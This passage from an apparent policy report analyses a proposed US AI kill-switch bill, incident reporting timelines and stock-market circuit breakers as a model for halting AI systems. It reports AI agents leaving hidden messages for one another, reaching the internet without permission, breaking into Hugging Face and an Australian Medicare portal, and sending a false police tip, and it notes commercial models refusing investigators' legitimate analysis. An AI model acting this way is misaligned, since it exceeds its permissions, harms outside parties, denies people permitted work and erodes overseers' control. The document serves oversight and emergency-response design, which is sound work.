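If the bill's revenue test applies to each model separately, no model is covered in the year of its release, because it earned nothing the year before. Fable 5, released in June 2026, would have been exempt until January 2027. A court might well decide that the test applies to a company's whole family of models. But a company resisting an order would argue that it applies to each model separately, and the bill's wording gives that reading some support.

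The department could fix this, because the bill requires it to update its definitions of covered companies and systems within 90 days and every year after that, considering factors such as national security and how developers release their weights. The bill doesn't let officials decide which security incidents count, though Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that it would. Correcting a flaw in the definition of an incident would therefore probably take another act of Congress.

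#### What a company must be able to do

Within 90 days of enactment, the department would have to issue a rule requiring covered companies to maintain the technical ability to stop inference, cut off user access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. The bill doesn't mention stopping a training run. "Shut down" might cover that, but the bill doesn't define the term, and the other listed abilities all concern a model in use.

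The department must also consider a graduated approach, in which a company might first slow the system down, disable one dangerous capability or move customers to an earlier version, and shut everything off only if that failed. Officials must also weigh the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure. Both requirements are sensible, and a graduated approach is better than an order that can only be on or off.

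#### What counts as an incident

The Secretary can issue an order only after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. There are four kinds:

- interference with a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- conduct that the developer or operator did not intend and that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage;
- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
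- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by changing its own safety restrictions or getting hold of its own weights without permission.

Only the second kind requires harm, so officials could sometimes act before there are casualties. Some of the others are broad enough on paper to cover a coding agent that hid a trivial mistake from its monitor. The main protection against overreaction is that the order must be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident.

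The list is also much too narrow in another way, because the power applies only after something on the list has happened. Suppose a developer's tests showed convincingly that its new model could guide a novice through making a dangerous pathogen. The Secretary could not act until someone died, because no covered incident would have occurred. Thieves could also copy the weights without triggering the power, since the clause about weights applies only when the model itself obtains them. The bill would not have covered the June suspension either, since nobody had reported a model disobeying, hiding anything or causing mass harm.

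This is strange, because the bill's section on technical capability does anticipate the earlier stage, with graduated measures that apply when there is "evidence of a credible risk" of an incident. Using the same test for the emergency power would let the Secretary act on a good warning. It would also make wrongful halts more likely, but the proportionality requirement could limit a weakly supported order to a mild measure, such as slowing the model or suspending some accounts.

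#### How the order works

The Secretary acts through the director of the department's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and must consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, neither of whom has a veto. The bill sets no standard of proof for the Secretary's determination and has no provision for what happens if either official the Secretary must consult can't be reached.

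A company that receives an order must preserve the model's weights and operating records, tell users how the order affects them as far as practicable, and confirm that it has complied. The department must then verify compliance, if necessary by inspecting the site. In June, customers learned of the shutdown when their work stopped, so the duty to notify them would be an improvement. The bill also requires a report to Congress but sets no deadline.

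The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the order stays in force meanwhile. If the Secretary doesn't answer within five days, the request fails. The company can also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. The order has no expiry date, so a department in disarray could leave a halt in place by doing nothing.

Defying an emergency order can cost a company up to $20 million a day, ten times the maximum for other violations. Over a full year that comes to $7.3 billion, so a company earning more than that from the halted model could, on a crude calculation, find it cheaper to pay. The government could also ask a court to order compliance, which would probably worry the company more.

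One clause weakens all of this. A violation caused by a technical defect doesn't count as a violation if the company fixes the defect within 30 days of discovering it. The clause covers the whole section, including emergency orders, so a company whose kill switch failed during a crisis could apparently take up to 30 days to repair it without penalty. The grace period is reasonable for a late report or a faulty log, but Congress should exclude emergency orders from it.

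### Why the bill might have missed the Hugging Face breach

OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that an autonomous agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) presents the breach as the reason for the bill, which followed two days after the disclosure. But the copy on Lieu's website has a drafting date of 13 July, so the sponsors had probably written most of it before they knew the details. That may be why the bill fits the case so badly.

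The bill excludes events that occur in "red-teaming or other structured testing". This exclusion could cover the breach, which began during an internal evaluation in which OpenAI prompted its models to attempt advanced attacks. Government lawyers could argue that the breach wasn't red-teaming, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment and an agent inside another company's systems has plainly left one. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing" or limit it to controlled environments.

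OpenAI had also told the models to look for ways to break into systems, so the company could say that the agent pursued the intended goal in a way nobody intended.

The Secretary might have been able to halt OpenAI's public model while an unreleased one kept running inside the company. According to Roll Call, the agent combined OpenAI's GPT with a model that the company had not yet released. An unreleased model has no outside customers and no revenue, so on the narrow reading the bill doesn't cover it. A better draft would cover any sufficiently large model that a developer runs, released or not, and would treat an incident as outside testing once its effects leave the test environment.

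Supporters mostly defend the basic idea. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, said in a statement quoted by Roll Call that no law guarantees that the companies building the most powerful models can shut them down. The bill's duty to maintain a shutdown capability would help fill that gap even if the Secretary never issued an order. Lieu also wants the government to have "clear authority and process", which the June letter lacked. Moran argues that AI will and should keep advancing, provided that people can still control it.

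The bill was still with the House Homeland Security Committee in late November. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in early January, when unpassed bills lapse. If that fails, he will have another chance in the next Congress, because Democrats will control the House and have elected him to their fourth-highest post there.

### Rival proposals in Congress

Three other bills would give the main role to a new regulator in the Commerce Department. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare them in *The strongest AI bills yet* and find that all three would let the government block dangerous models. The bills differ in how much the government would have to know and do before it could act.

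The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft by two Democrats and a Republican, comes closest to filling the gaps in Lieu's bill. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before both internal and external deployment. It would also let officials limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities, or the resources used to develop them. Those limits would apply during training, which H.R. 9917 does not cover. Jacobs also promises emergency authority to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger", which would let officials act before an incident occurred (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

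A general test such as "serious and immediate danger" is vague. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, a commentary for corporate risk managers, objects that the phrase calls for judgement rather than measurement, so whoever holds the power will have to work out what it means under pressure. The criticism is fair, but a precise list can also go wrong, as H.R. 9917 shows. A law could combine the two by listing events that always justify an order and adding a general test for dangers that nobody foresaw.

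Hashim and colleagues think the SAFE AI Act's biggest problem is that most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. The Commerce Secretary would almost immediately gain the emergency power to order a halt, but during those 18 months would lack most of the testing system meant to show when one was needed.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. If a funding lapse sent the regulator's staff home, a new model would stay off the market until they returned, whereas under an emergency power it would be released unless someone stopped it. The government would still need a power to halt models that become dangerous after they are approved.

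The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three and sets no binding federal safety standards. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the original version in July, and Trahan has since revised it. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a forum post about the original, notes that three of the bill's four definitions of a critical safety incident required no harm, but objects that the government would see a lot and could act only on large events. If officials have to wait for damage before they can act, early reports are of limited use in a crisis.

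The developers' own proposals have shifted. In October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the bill was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it legally harder than it already was to keep a dangerous model off the market. A month later Dario Amodei outlined a stronger law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), under which the government could block risky training. He also suggested that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. This would give officials time to examine the model before it sped up work on its successor, without having to prove an emergency first.

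A Senate draft that negotiators discussed in September would have let the government block unsafe models while overriding state AI laws, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. The same week, Stanciuc (2026) reported on Kennedy's kill switch bill, Bernie Sanders's call to ban superintelligence and a safety bill from Josh Hawley in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, and found no timetable for a vote on any of them. In an open letter to Senate leaders, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other organisations asked for binding government standards and for independent evaluation of models before companies deploy them, even internally. They argued that voluntary commitments reach only as far as the companies allow.

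### What the states can add

California, New York and Illinois have all passed laws on frontier AI, but these mainly require developers to disclose information. California's SB 53 requires the largest companies to publish their safety protocols and report the most critical incidents, and it protects whistleblowers, according to *What They Are Saying* from the Office of Senator Scott Wiener. New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach. Illinois will add annual independent audits from 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) from the law firm Morrison Foerster. Audits and reports could supply the evidence for a halt, but the authority to order one would have to come from elsewhere.

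Even the reports may come late. *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a comparison by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, explains that parts of the California and New York definitions of a critical safety incident require actual death, injury or loss of property. But both laws also count a model deceiving its developer to escape control or monitoring.

California may soon go further. In November the state published recommendations that included the authority to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, according to Bureau of AI, and the governor-elect promised to work on them with the legislature from January. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) reports that on 7 December state lawmakers introduced a package of bills that would temporarily ban self-improving AI and require emergency shutdown plans. A final law would need to both require these plans and give the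 state the power to make companies carry them out.

Another proposal, California's Keeping Human Control of AI Act, would cap the share of computing power that the five fastest-moving developers could spend on having AI improve itself, according to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026). The state's emergency services office would adjust the caps every quarter, which is far too slow for a crisis lasting days. But the office would also receive independently verified safety reports each month, so it would at least know the companies and roughly what they were doing when an emergency began.

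Anthropic and OpenAI both have their headquarters in San Francisco, so a halt order from California would reach the people who can switch their models off, wherever the data centres are. The companies would probably argue that one state can't regulate computing in another. Congress could also take away a state's power to order a halt. The original FRONTIER Act would have barred states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers in several areas, including audits and incident reporting. Trahan's revision would keep state laws that are more protective than the federal one, and Jacobs also describes the SAFE AI Act as a floor. If Congress lets states keep stronger laws, two governments could have the power to halt the same model, and a company would need to know what to do when only one of them gave the order.

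## Setting a time limit for each step from warning to halt

A halt order achieves very little if it comes after the harm has become irreversible, even if its legal basis is sound. The first step in designing a halt authority is therefore to estimate how long the whole process from warning to halt would take, and to compare that with the time likely to be available.

The process has seven steps: detecting the problem, reporting it to people who can act, assessing the evidence, deciding what to do, delivering the order to the developer, carrying it out, and confirming that the model has stopped. The total time for these steps, less any overlap, must be shorter than the time between the start of the problem and the point of no return, such as when a full copy of the weights leaves the developer's control. Time that passes before anyone notices the problem counts toward this limit.

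Nobody will know the exact point of no return in advance, so planners have to assume one for each kind of crisis, give every step a time limit, and keep some hours in reserve. The reserve matters more than one might expect, because if each of the seven steps has a 90% chance of finishing within its limit, and the steps are independent, the chance that all seven do is only 48%.

### The sum for June 2026

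The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offers public times for most of the steps.

| Step | What happened | Time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Detect and report | Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, and Amazon warned officials on the evening of 11 June | About two days |
| Assess | Officials met the next morning and made their first demand at 1 p.m. | Less than a day |
| Decide and deliver | The letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. | 4 hours 21 minutes |
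| Carry out | Fable 5 stopped answering at 9:59 p.m. | 4 hours 38 minutes |
| Confirm | No official check is public | Unknown |

Access ended about nine hours after the first demand and less than five hours after the letter. Even with a formal order, Anthropic took three times the 90 minutes officials had first allowed, so a plan that depends on a 90-minute shutdown should require the developer to demonstrate one beforehand.

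Some of the steps could have overlapped. While Anthropic's leaders argued with officials, its engineers could have prepared to switch the models off. Armies use a "warning order" to tell a unit to get ready without committing anyone to the operation. A halt authority could issue a similar order, leaving officials free to decide against a halt.

Detection was unusually quick in this case, because a large business partner went looking for flaws and knew whom to call.

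### A 72-hour crisis that starts on a Friday evening

Suppose at 6 p.m. on a Friday a developer's monitoring software flags an internal model that has begun sending pieces of its own weights to an outside server. The copy will be complete at 6 p.m. on Monday. The hours below are invented, though two have real precedents. Officials left a warning unread for about 36 hours in one case described later, and Anthropic needed nearly five hours to carry out the June order.

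| Step | Without preparation | Hours | With a limit for each step | Hours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Detect | An engineer reads the alert on Saturday morning | 15 | The alert pages somebody on duty | 1 |
| Report | Lawyers clear an email by Saturday night, and officials open it on Monday morning | 48 | The developer phones a duty officer | 2 |
| Assess | Analysts rush through the evidence | 6 | Analysts also get a second opinion | 12 |
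| Decide | Officials consult and choose | 4 | The same | 4 |
| Deliver | The order reaches the developer | 1 | The same | 1 |
| Carry out | Engineers stop the model | 5 | The same | 5 |
| Confirm | The developer says it has stopped | 4 | Inspectors look for other copies | 12 |
| **Total** | | **83** | | **37** |

The unprepared government completes the halt at 5 a.m. on Tuesday, 11 hours after the copy was complete. A law that only made officials decide faster would fail here, because reporting alone took 48 hours. Halving the time for every step from assessment onwards would save only ten hours, and the halt would still come an hour too late.

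The prepared government saves time at the start and spends some of it on assessment and confirmation, where extra hours reduce the risk of a wrongful or incomplete halt. It still has 35 hours in reserve. Only the prepared government could still act in time if the copying had started a day before the alert.

### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

The best public record of how long these steps take inside a company comes from an incident that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026. OpenAI later published a technical report with times for the main events. The company had been running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws, with some of its usual safeguards switched off to measure the models' full abilities. An internal research model, which OpenAI never meant to release, did most of the damage, and GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part. OpenAI had not told either model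 to attack another company.

| Date (2026, UTC) | What the agents did | What people did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 12 May | Began leaving messages for one another on a shared internal service | No recorded response |
| About 26 May | Reached the internet without permission | An internal team noticed some of this |
| 26–27 June | Took control of the shared service during a test | A monitoring tool raised an alert, and on-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
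| 4–7 July | Overloaded the service until it failed | OpenAI found the intrusion, rebuilt the service and resumed cyber tests on 7 July |
| 8 July | Reached the internet again | No recorded response |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detected the intrusion within days |
| 16 July | | Hugging Face disclosed the attack |
| 17 July | | OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attack had affected its data |
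| 19 July | Gained wide access to OpenAI's own systems | An alert came at 12:03, and responders began stopping the tests at 17:37 |
| 20 July | | OpenAI realised that its agents were probably responsible and told Hugging Face |
| 21 July | | OpenAI told the public |
| 23–29 July | | OpenAI shut down the research model and its relatives |

According to OpenAI's timeline, almost eight days passed between the agents' first commands on Hugging Face's machines and the alert on 19 July. Responders began stopping the tests about five and a half hours later, so detection took roughly 97% of the total time. The Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack* reports that Hugging Face gives a slightly earlier start, 9 July, and counts more than 17,600 hacking actions.

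The agents moved much faster, going from running code on one Hugging Face machine to administrator-level access across several groups of machines in under 13 hours. A response of five and a half hours could have limited this spread if it had begun at once. But on 19 July, a response of that length still gave the agents time to read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and access keys, in OpenAI's own cloud.

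*OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had earlier warnings. In May, the internal team that saw the agents' messages did not convey their significance to the company's own incident managers, who still did not appreciate it in early July. On 27 June, the alert reached the right responders, who traced it to the right test but judged that the test could continue. The alert may have looked routine because a hacking test naturally produces suspicious traffic.

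The evidence was also split between the two companies. Hugging Face knew that an AI agent had attacked it, but its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) said the company did not know which model was behind the attack. OpenAI had the model but, according to Fortune's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (2026), apparently did not know that it had hacked an outside company. The companies were in contact on 17 July but took three more days to discover that they were investigating the same event. By then or soon afterwards, Hugging Face's investigators had found the name of an OpenAI server in their evidence. If victims could send such details to every large developer at once, and developers had to search their records within a day, this step could probably take hours instead of days.

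Assessment went better. Hugging Face used AI to reconstruct the attack in hours, which would normally have taken days. But the commercial models it tried first refused to process the attack records because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so it had to switch to an open-weight model. Any government team that expects to rely on AI for analysis should check in advance that the model will do that analysis and that it isn't the model the team may have to halt.

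The last steps took longer than anything in the June suspension. OpenAI reported that it had shut down all workloads of the research model's family by 23 July, four days after it began stopping the tests. It stopped training and inference for the model and its derivatives on 25 July, and on 29 July it shut down one more checkpoint it had since found. OpenAI was halting its own internal model, with no legal dispute and strong reasons to hurry, and it still took ten days to find and shut down the last running copy. An outside inspector would probably need longer, so the 12 hours for confirmation in the Friday example may be quite optimistic.

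### The Medicare breach and the false police tip

In two other cases the delay ran to almost three months. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the longer one from emails and texts that the Australian government tabled in parliament. On 19 June an internal OpenAI agent, which somebody had asked to research medical spending, broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after a review of past activity, and emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible, on 10 September. (The prime minister at first gave the date of the breach as 18 July, but the tabled documents and Coker (2026), in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, both place it in June.)

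| Step | Time taken |
| --- | --- |
| OpenAI finds and records the breach | Up to 54 days |
| OpenAI tells the agency | At least 29 days |
| The agency notices the email | Almost 36 hours |
| The agency confirms the security flaw | About four more days |
| The prime minister's office hears of it | Nine days after the email |

Even then, officials were not confident they knew what the agent had done until OpenAI briefed them on 22 September, according to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026). Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the company had taken "way too long".

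The agency's own delay is partly OpenAI's fault. OpenAI sent the email to an address for tip-offs from the public, described a "security vulnerability", and said it had found no evidence of access to patients' records. Staff had little reason to treat it as urgent, and the harm seems to have been small. They would presumably have passed the message on faster if its heading had said that OpenAI's AI agent had broken into the agency's server.

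The other case began on 18 July, when an Anthropic model submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic did not find out for more than two months (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip*). It told the police on 7 October, 81 days after the tip, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026). The tip seems to have wasted little police time. But for weeks neither Anthropic nor the police realised that an AI model had done something it shouldn't have, and a halt authority could not have responded until someone did.

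These cases are a biased sample, because developers found two of them by searching old records, and incidents that are caught quickly rarely make the news. Still, they show that detection and reporting can each take weeks, even at companies with large security teams.

### Which reporting deadlines could inform a decision within days

Laws can set a deadline for reporting a problem, but not for noticing one. California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report, and New York's RAISE Act will give them 72 hours when it takes effect in January 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). H.R. 9917, the AI Kill Switch Act, would also allow 15 days. The EU AI Act requires providers of the riskiest general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The EU's voluntary *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) translates this into deadlines of two days for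 serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for most other serious harm.

On 5 July, OpenAI discovered that agents had taken over an internal service. The break-in at Hugging Face began six days later, which makes the case a useful test of the time limits.

| Rule | Time allowed | Report due if the clock had started on 5 July |
| --- | --- | --- |
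| New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours | 8 July, before the break-in |
| EU code, for a serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | 10 July, before the break-in |
| California's SB 53 | 15 days | 20 July, a week after it ended |
| H.R. 9917 (proposed) | 15 days | 20 July, a week after it ended |

A 15-day deadline helps people learn from incidents but is nearly useless for stopping one. Even a 72-hour deadline would use up all the time available in the Friday example. SB 53 also gives a developer 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority about an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and a report that fast could inform a decision within days. But a model copying its own weights might not meet that test, since nobody is in obvious physical danger yet.

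Shorter deadlines would not have been enough in July. A deadline starts to run only when the developer recognises a reportable incident, and on 5 July OpenAI apparently thought the problem was a flaw in third-party software, which it reported to the software's maker the next day. State reports also go to state offices that cannot order a halt, so someone there would have to pass the warning on. H.R. 9917 gives the power to order a halt to the federal department that its reporting system is meant to inform, and Congress could easily amend the bill to require a first notice within a few hours instead of 15 days.

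### Warning indicators

A developer is more likely to recognise an incident in time if it has agreed beforehand on what counts as a warning. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, adapt a method that intelligence agencies use to watch for threats such as an approaching attack. They list seven indicators that people may be losing control of an AI system:

- scheming, or secretly pursuing goals its developers did not intend;
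- manipulation of people, or coordination with other AI systems to get around human control;
- deception;
- resisting shutdown or correction;
- acquiring resources without permission;
- competently pursuing the wrong goal in a new situation;
- gradual drift away from its intended behaviour.

They then define warning levels from 0, where nobody has observed any indicator, to 5, where control has fundamentally failed and corrective measures don't work. Level 1 covers behaviour seen only in research or controlled tests. Level 4 includes widespread incidents in deployed systems, three or more indicators in a single case, and measurable harm.

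This is a good way to brief a minister on the general state of AI risk, and a government could tie preparations to it, for example by staffing a duty desk at weekends from level 3. It is less suited to deciding overnight whether to halt one model. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues find that all seven indicators have already appeared, in deployed products as well as experiments, so the presence of one can't by itself justify a halt. Officials could also easily spend a night arguing over which level applies. The Hugging Face incident, for example, began in a test, which suggests level 1, but it harmed another company and combined several indicators, which suggests level 4.

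Somani and colleagues found in 2025 that developers' safety frameworks had no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. OpenAI is now writing triggers based on particular behaviours, including attempts to cross a security boundary, unauthorised coordination between agents and getting around another company's defences. Under a rule like that, the messages that an internal team saw in May should have gone to senior staff within hours, whether or not anybody thought them dangerous.

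### Contact points that work at weekends

The events in these cases fell on or just before a weekend or holiday. The alert that OpenAI's staff dismissed came on a Saturday, the overloaded service failed on the Fourth of July, the break-in at Hugging Face spread over a weekend, and the final alert came on a Sunday. The June letter to Anthropic arrived late on a Friday afternoon.

Both companies have since changed how they respond to alerts. Hugging Face says that a serious alert now reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. OpenAI's most severe alerts page staff around the clock, and staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI is also working on a way to end a test automatically if nobody answers the page. It says that its current monitoring would have caught the agents more than a day before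 they breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, though OpenAI made the estimate with hindsight, and the alert on 27 June reached people who then let the test continue. The 30-minute rule is probably the more important change, because it makes pausing the default when staff are unsure.

Governments need the equivalent, and it may cost them little. Services Australia already had a 24-hour security centre, but OpenAI's email went to an inbox that staff checked once a day. A halt authority should publish one telephone number that a duty officer always answers, give it to every frontier developer, and keep a matching number for each of them. Somani and colleagues also recommend protected channels for a developer's employees to raise concerns, which would help if the company were slow to call.

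### The price in false alarms

Faster reports will be wrong more often, because the people sending them will have had less time to check. There could be many false alarms. OpenAI's review of past activity, which uncovered the Medicare breach, covered "billions" of test and training runs. If monitoring software raised one false alarm per million runs, two billion runs would produce 2,000.

Most false alarms do little harm inside a company, since pausing one experiment for an hour delays little work. They do more harm when staff get used to them and start to dismiss real alerts. For a government, false alarms mainly take up analysts' time. Suppose developers made 100 early calls a year, only one of them mattered, and each took two days of an analyst's work. That comes to 200 working days, or roughly one full-time employee, which is a very small commitment for a government to make so that it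 hears about the real emergency early, even on a Friday night.

Halting a model after each of those calls would be ruinous, so the duty to report early has to be separate from the decision to halt. A two-part report is probably the most practical arrangement. The developer phones within a few hours to say what it has seen and what it doesn't yet know, then sends a full written account within days. It can withdraw the warning later without penalty. If the law punished mistaken calls, or if every call led to a shutdown, companies would wait until they were sure, and reporting would again take weeks.

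## Choosing triggers, with lessons from stock market circuit breakers

Most early reports should not stop a model, so someone has to choose in advance which events pause it automatically and which only require an official to decide whether to pause it. Stock exchanges have used automatic stops since 1988, and their record is a good guide to what such rules can do and how they fail.

### How US exchanges stop all trading at once

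On 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large US companies, fell 22.6%. A presidential task force concluded that a bad enough panic halts trading anyway, through chaos and system failure, and that it was far better to design the halts in advance. The exchanges adopted their first circuit breakers the next year.

The current rule compares the S&P 500, a broader index, with its value at the previous day's close.

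| Fall in the S&P 500 | From 9:30 a.m. to 3:25 p.m. | After 3:25 p.m. |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 7% | 15-minute halt, at most once a day | No halt |
| 13% | 15-minute halt, at most once a day | No halt |
| 20% | Market closes for the day | Market closes for the day |

A central data system receives a new value of the index every second. When the index's fall reaches a threshold, the system sends a message to every exchange and they all stop trading, without anyone having to judge whether the fall was justified. After 15 minutes, each stock's home exchange restarts trading in that stock with an auction.

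The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) recounts that the exchanges needed several attempts to find these thresholds. The original rule halted trading when the Dow fell 250 points, which was 12% of its value in 1988. The exchanges later raised this to 350 points, but the index had grown so much that 350 points was a fall of only 4.54% when the breaker first halted trading in October 1997. The market had fallen that far on 11 earlier days since 1945. The exchanges then switched to percentages. An AI trigger set at a fixed amount, such as a certain number of gigabytes of data leaving a building, would go out of date in the same way, and probably faster.

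### The four halts of March 2020

The market-wide breaker fired once between 1988 and the start of 2020. It then fired four times in ten days as the COVID-19 pandemic spread, each time at the 7% threshold.

| Date | Halt began (US Eastern) | Lowest point that day | Close |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 9 March | 9:34:13 a.m. | −8.0% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 a.m. | −9.6% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 a.m. | −12.2% | −12.0% |
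| 18 March | 12:56:17 p.m. | −9.8% | −5.2% |

The halts went well mechanically. Trading in more than 9,000 stocks and other securities stopped on time, and every stock in the S&P 500 was trading again within 15 minutes of the end of each halt. The New York Stock Exchange opened a conference call with the other exchanges and the regulators before each threshold was reached, and kept it open until everything had restarted. But CME, the main exchange for stock index futures (contracts to buy or sell at a later date), didn't receive the automatic message. Its staff stopped trading by hand about a minute late, and traders exchanged some 4,400 contracts in the meantime.

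It is less clear that the halts calmed investors. The Working Group found that second-to-second price swings subsided after trading resumed, and the World Federation of Exchanges, a trade body, also judged the breakers effective. But the exchanges were assessing their own system, and there was no second US market without a breaker to compare. Hui Chen, a finance professor at MIT, saw "no obvious signs of market dysfunction" as prices approached the threshold. He suggests in Vereckey's *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers* that the market would probably have been fine without the halts. Four halts in ten days can't settle whether the breakers helped, but they are much better evidence that a whole industry can stop and restart in an orderly way when it has agreed on the procedure beforehand.

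### A five-second pause and a one-cent share

In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, the Dow fell about 9% and rebounded within minutes. The market-wide circuit breaker did not trigger because its lowest threshold was then 10%, and that threshold stopped applying at 2:30 p.m., just before the worst of the fall.

A narrower rule did trigger at CME, pausing trading in its main S&P 500 futures contract for five seconds because a cascade of automatic sell orders was about to push the price outside a preset range. According to CME Group's *What Happened on May 6th?* (2010), the pause began at 2:45:28 p.m. Eastern time, exactly when the contract reached its low for the day, and the price then recovered. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* also reports that selling pressure eased and buyers returned after the pause. Although this is only one case and CME had an interest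 in presenting the pause as effective, the timing suggests that it helped.

Individual stocks kept falling because the stock exchanges did not stop together. The New York Stock Exchange interrupted normal trading in the consulting firm Accenture at 2:46:10 p.m., so orders went to other venues that were still trading normally. Less than two minutes later, Accenture shares sold for one cent. Halting a model on one cloud service but not on another would have the same defect.

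After the crash, US exchanges introduced pauses for single stocks and later refined them into a system of price bands. In *“Limit Up-Limit Down” Pilot Plan and Associated Events*, Moise and Flaherty (2017) explain that each band sets an upper and a lower limit around a stock's average price over roughly the previous five minutes. If buyers' and sellers' offers stay at a limit for 15 seconds, trading in the stock pauses everywhere for five minutes. Most of the time when offers reached a limit, they moved away within 15 seconds and trading didn't pause. Waiting briefly to see whether a signal persists is a simple way to filter out glitches, and an AI trigger could do the same whenever a short delay is safe.

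On the morning of 24 August 2015, a fall in Asian markets spread to New York. The price bands set off 1,278 halts, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* (2016). Of these, 1,058 were in 327 exchange-traded products, an average of more than three each. These products were mostly funds that hold a basket of stocks and trade like a single stock. Nearly half of the securities inside the funds had not started trading on the New York Stock Exchange at the open, so traders had little idea what the funds were worth. The pauses ended after five minutes even if traders still could not value the funds, and ICI, the US fund industry's association, notes that some halts came within a minute of trading starting or restarting.

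Hundreds of separate triggers were also responding to one event. Gerig and Murphy found in *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015* that the more closely a fund followed the S&P 500, the more likely its trading was to pause.

### China's breaker and the magnet effect

China introduced a market-wide breaker on 4 January 2016. A 5% move in an index of 300 large companies stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move closed the market for the day. The breaker closed the market on its first day and again on 7 January, with only 14 minutes of trading the second time. That was China's shortest trading day on record, according to the World Economic Forum's *What just happened to China's stock markets?* (2016). The regulator suspended the breaker that evening and said it had made the market more volatile.

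The thresholds were very tight for such a volatile market. *Chinese stock markets nosedive* (2016), from the Bank of Finland's research institute BOFIT, notes that the same rule would have suspended trading 20 times the previous summer. The breaker was only one cause of the fall, though. A six-month ban on sales by large shareholders was about to expire, which gave other investors a good reason to sell first.

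Many people blamed the "magnet effect", in which a nearby threshold speeds up the fall towards it. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) presents a mathematical model of how this could happen and compares the same market with and without a breaker. Investors can't sell during a halt, whatever news arrives, so they become less willing to hold shares as the price nears the threshold. The price then has to drop further to attract buyers, which brings it even closer to the threshold, so the chance of a halt rises faster and faster.

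They then tested the model on trades in S&P 500 futures from 2013 to 2020, measuring how far the market was from the nearest threshold. As the market neared the threshold, prices became more volatile, further falls became more likely and trading increased. This fits the model, but prices are probably volatile during large falls anyway, so it is hard to know how much the breaker added.

Other evidence is mixed. *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) examines a small group of stocks that reached their own daily price ceilings during a market collapse. By one measure, the pull towards those ceilings was six times stronger when the index came within 3% of the market-wide threshold. The Working Group found no magnet effect at 7% or 13%. It pointed out that the S&P 500 fell by just over 6% on 11 March 2020 before rebounding, and that none of the four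 falls that passed 7% reached 13%. This evidence is reassuring but thin, especially since three of the four halts came within six minutes of the opening, when overnight news was driving prices and investors had little time to react to the threshold.

*A survey on the magnet effect of circuit breakers in financial markets* (Sifat and Mohamad, 2020) finds the research inconsistent overall. Market-wide halts are too rare to study easily, rules differ between exchanges, and many early studies used daily prices, which can't show the last minutes before a halt. The magnet effect seems likely where thresholds are tight and halts are long, and may be negligible elsewhere.

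### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

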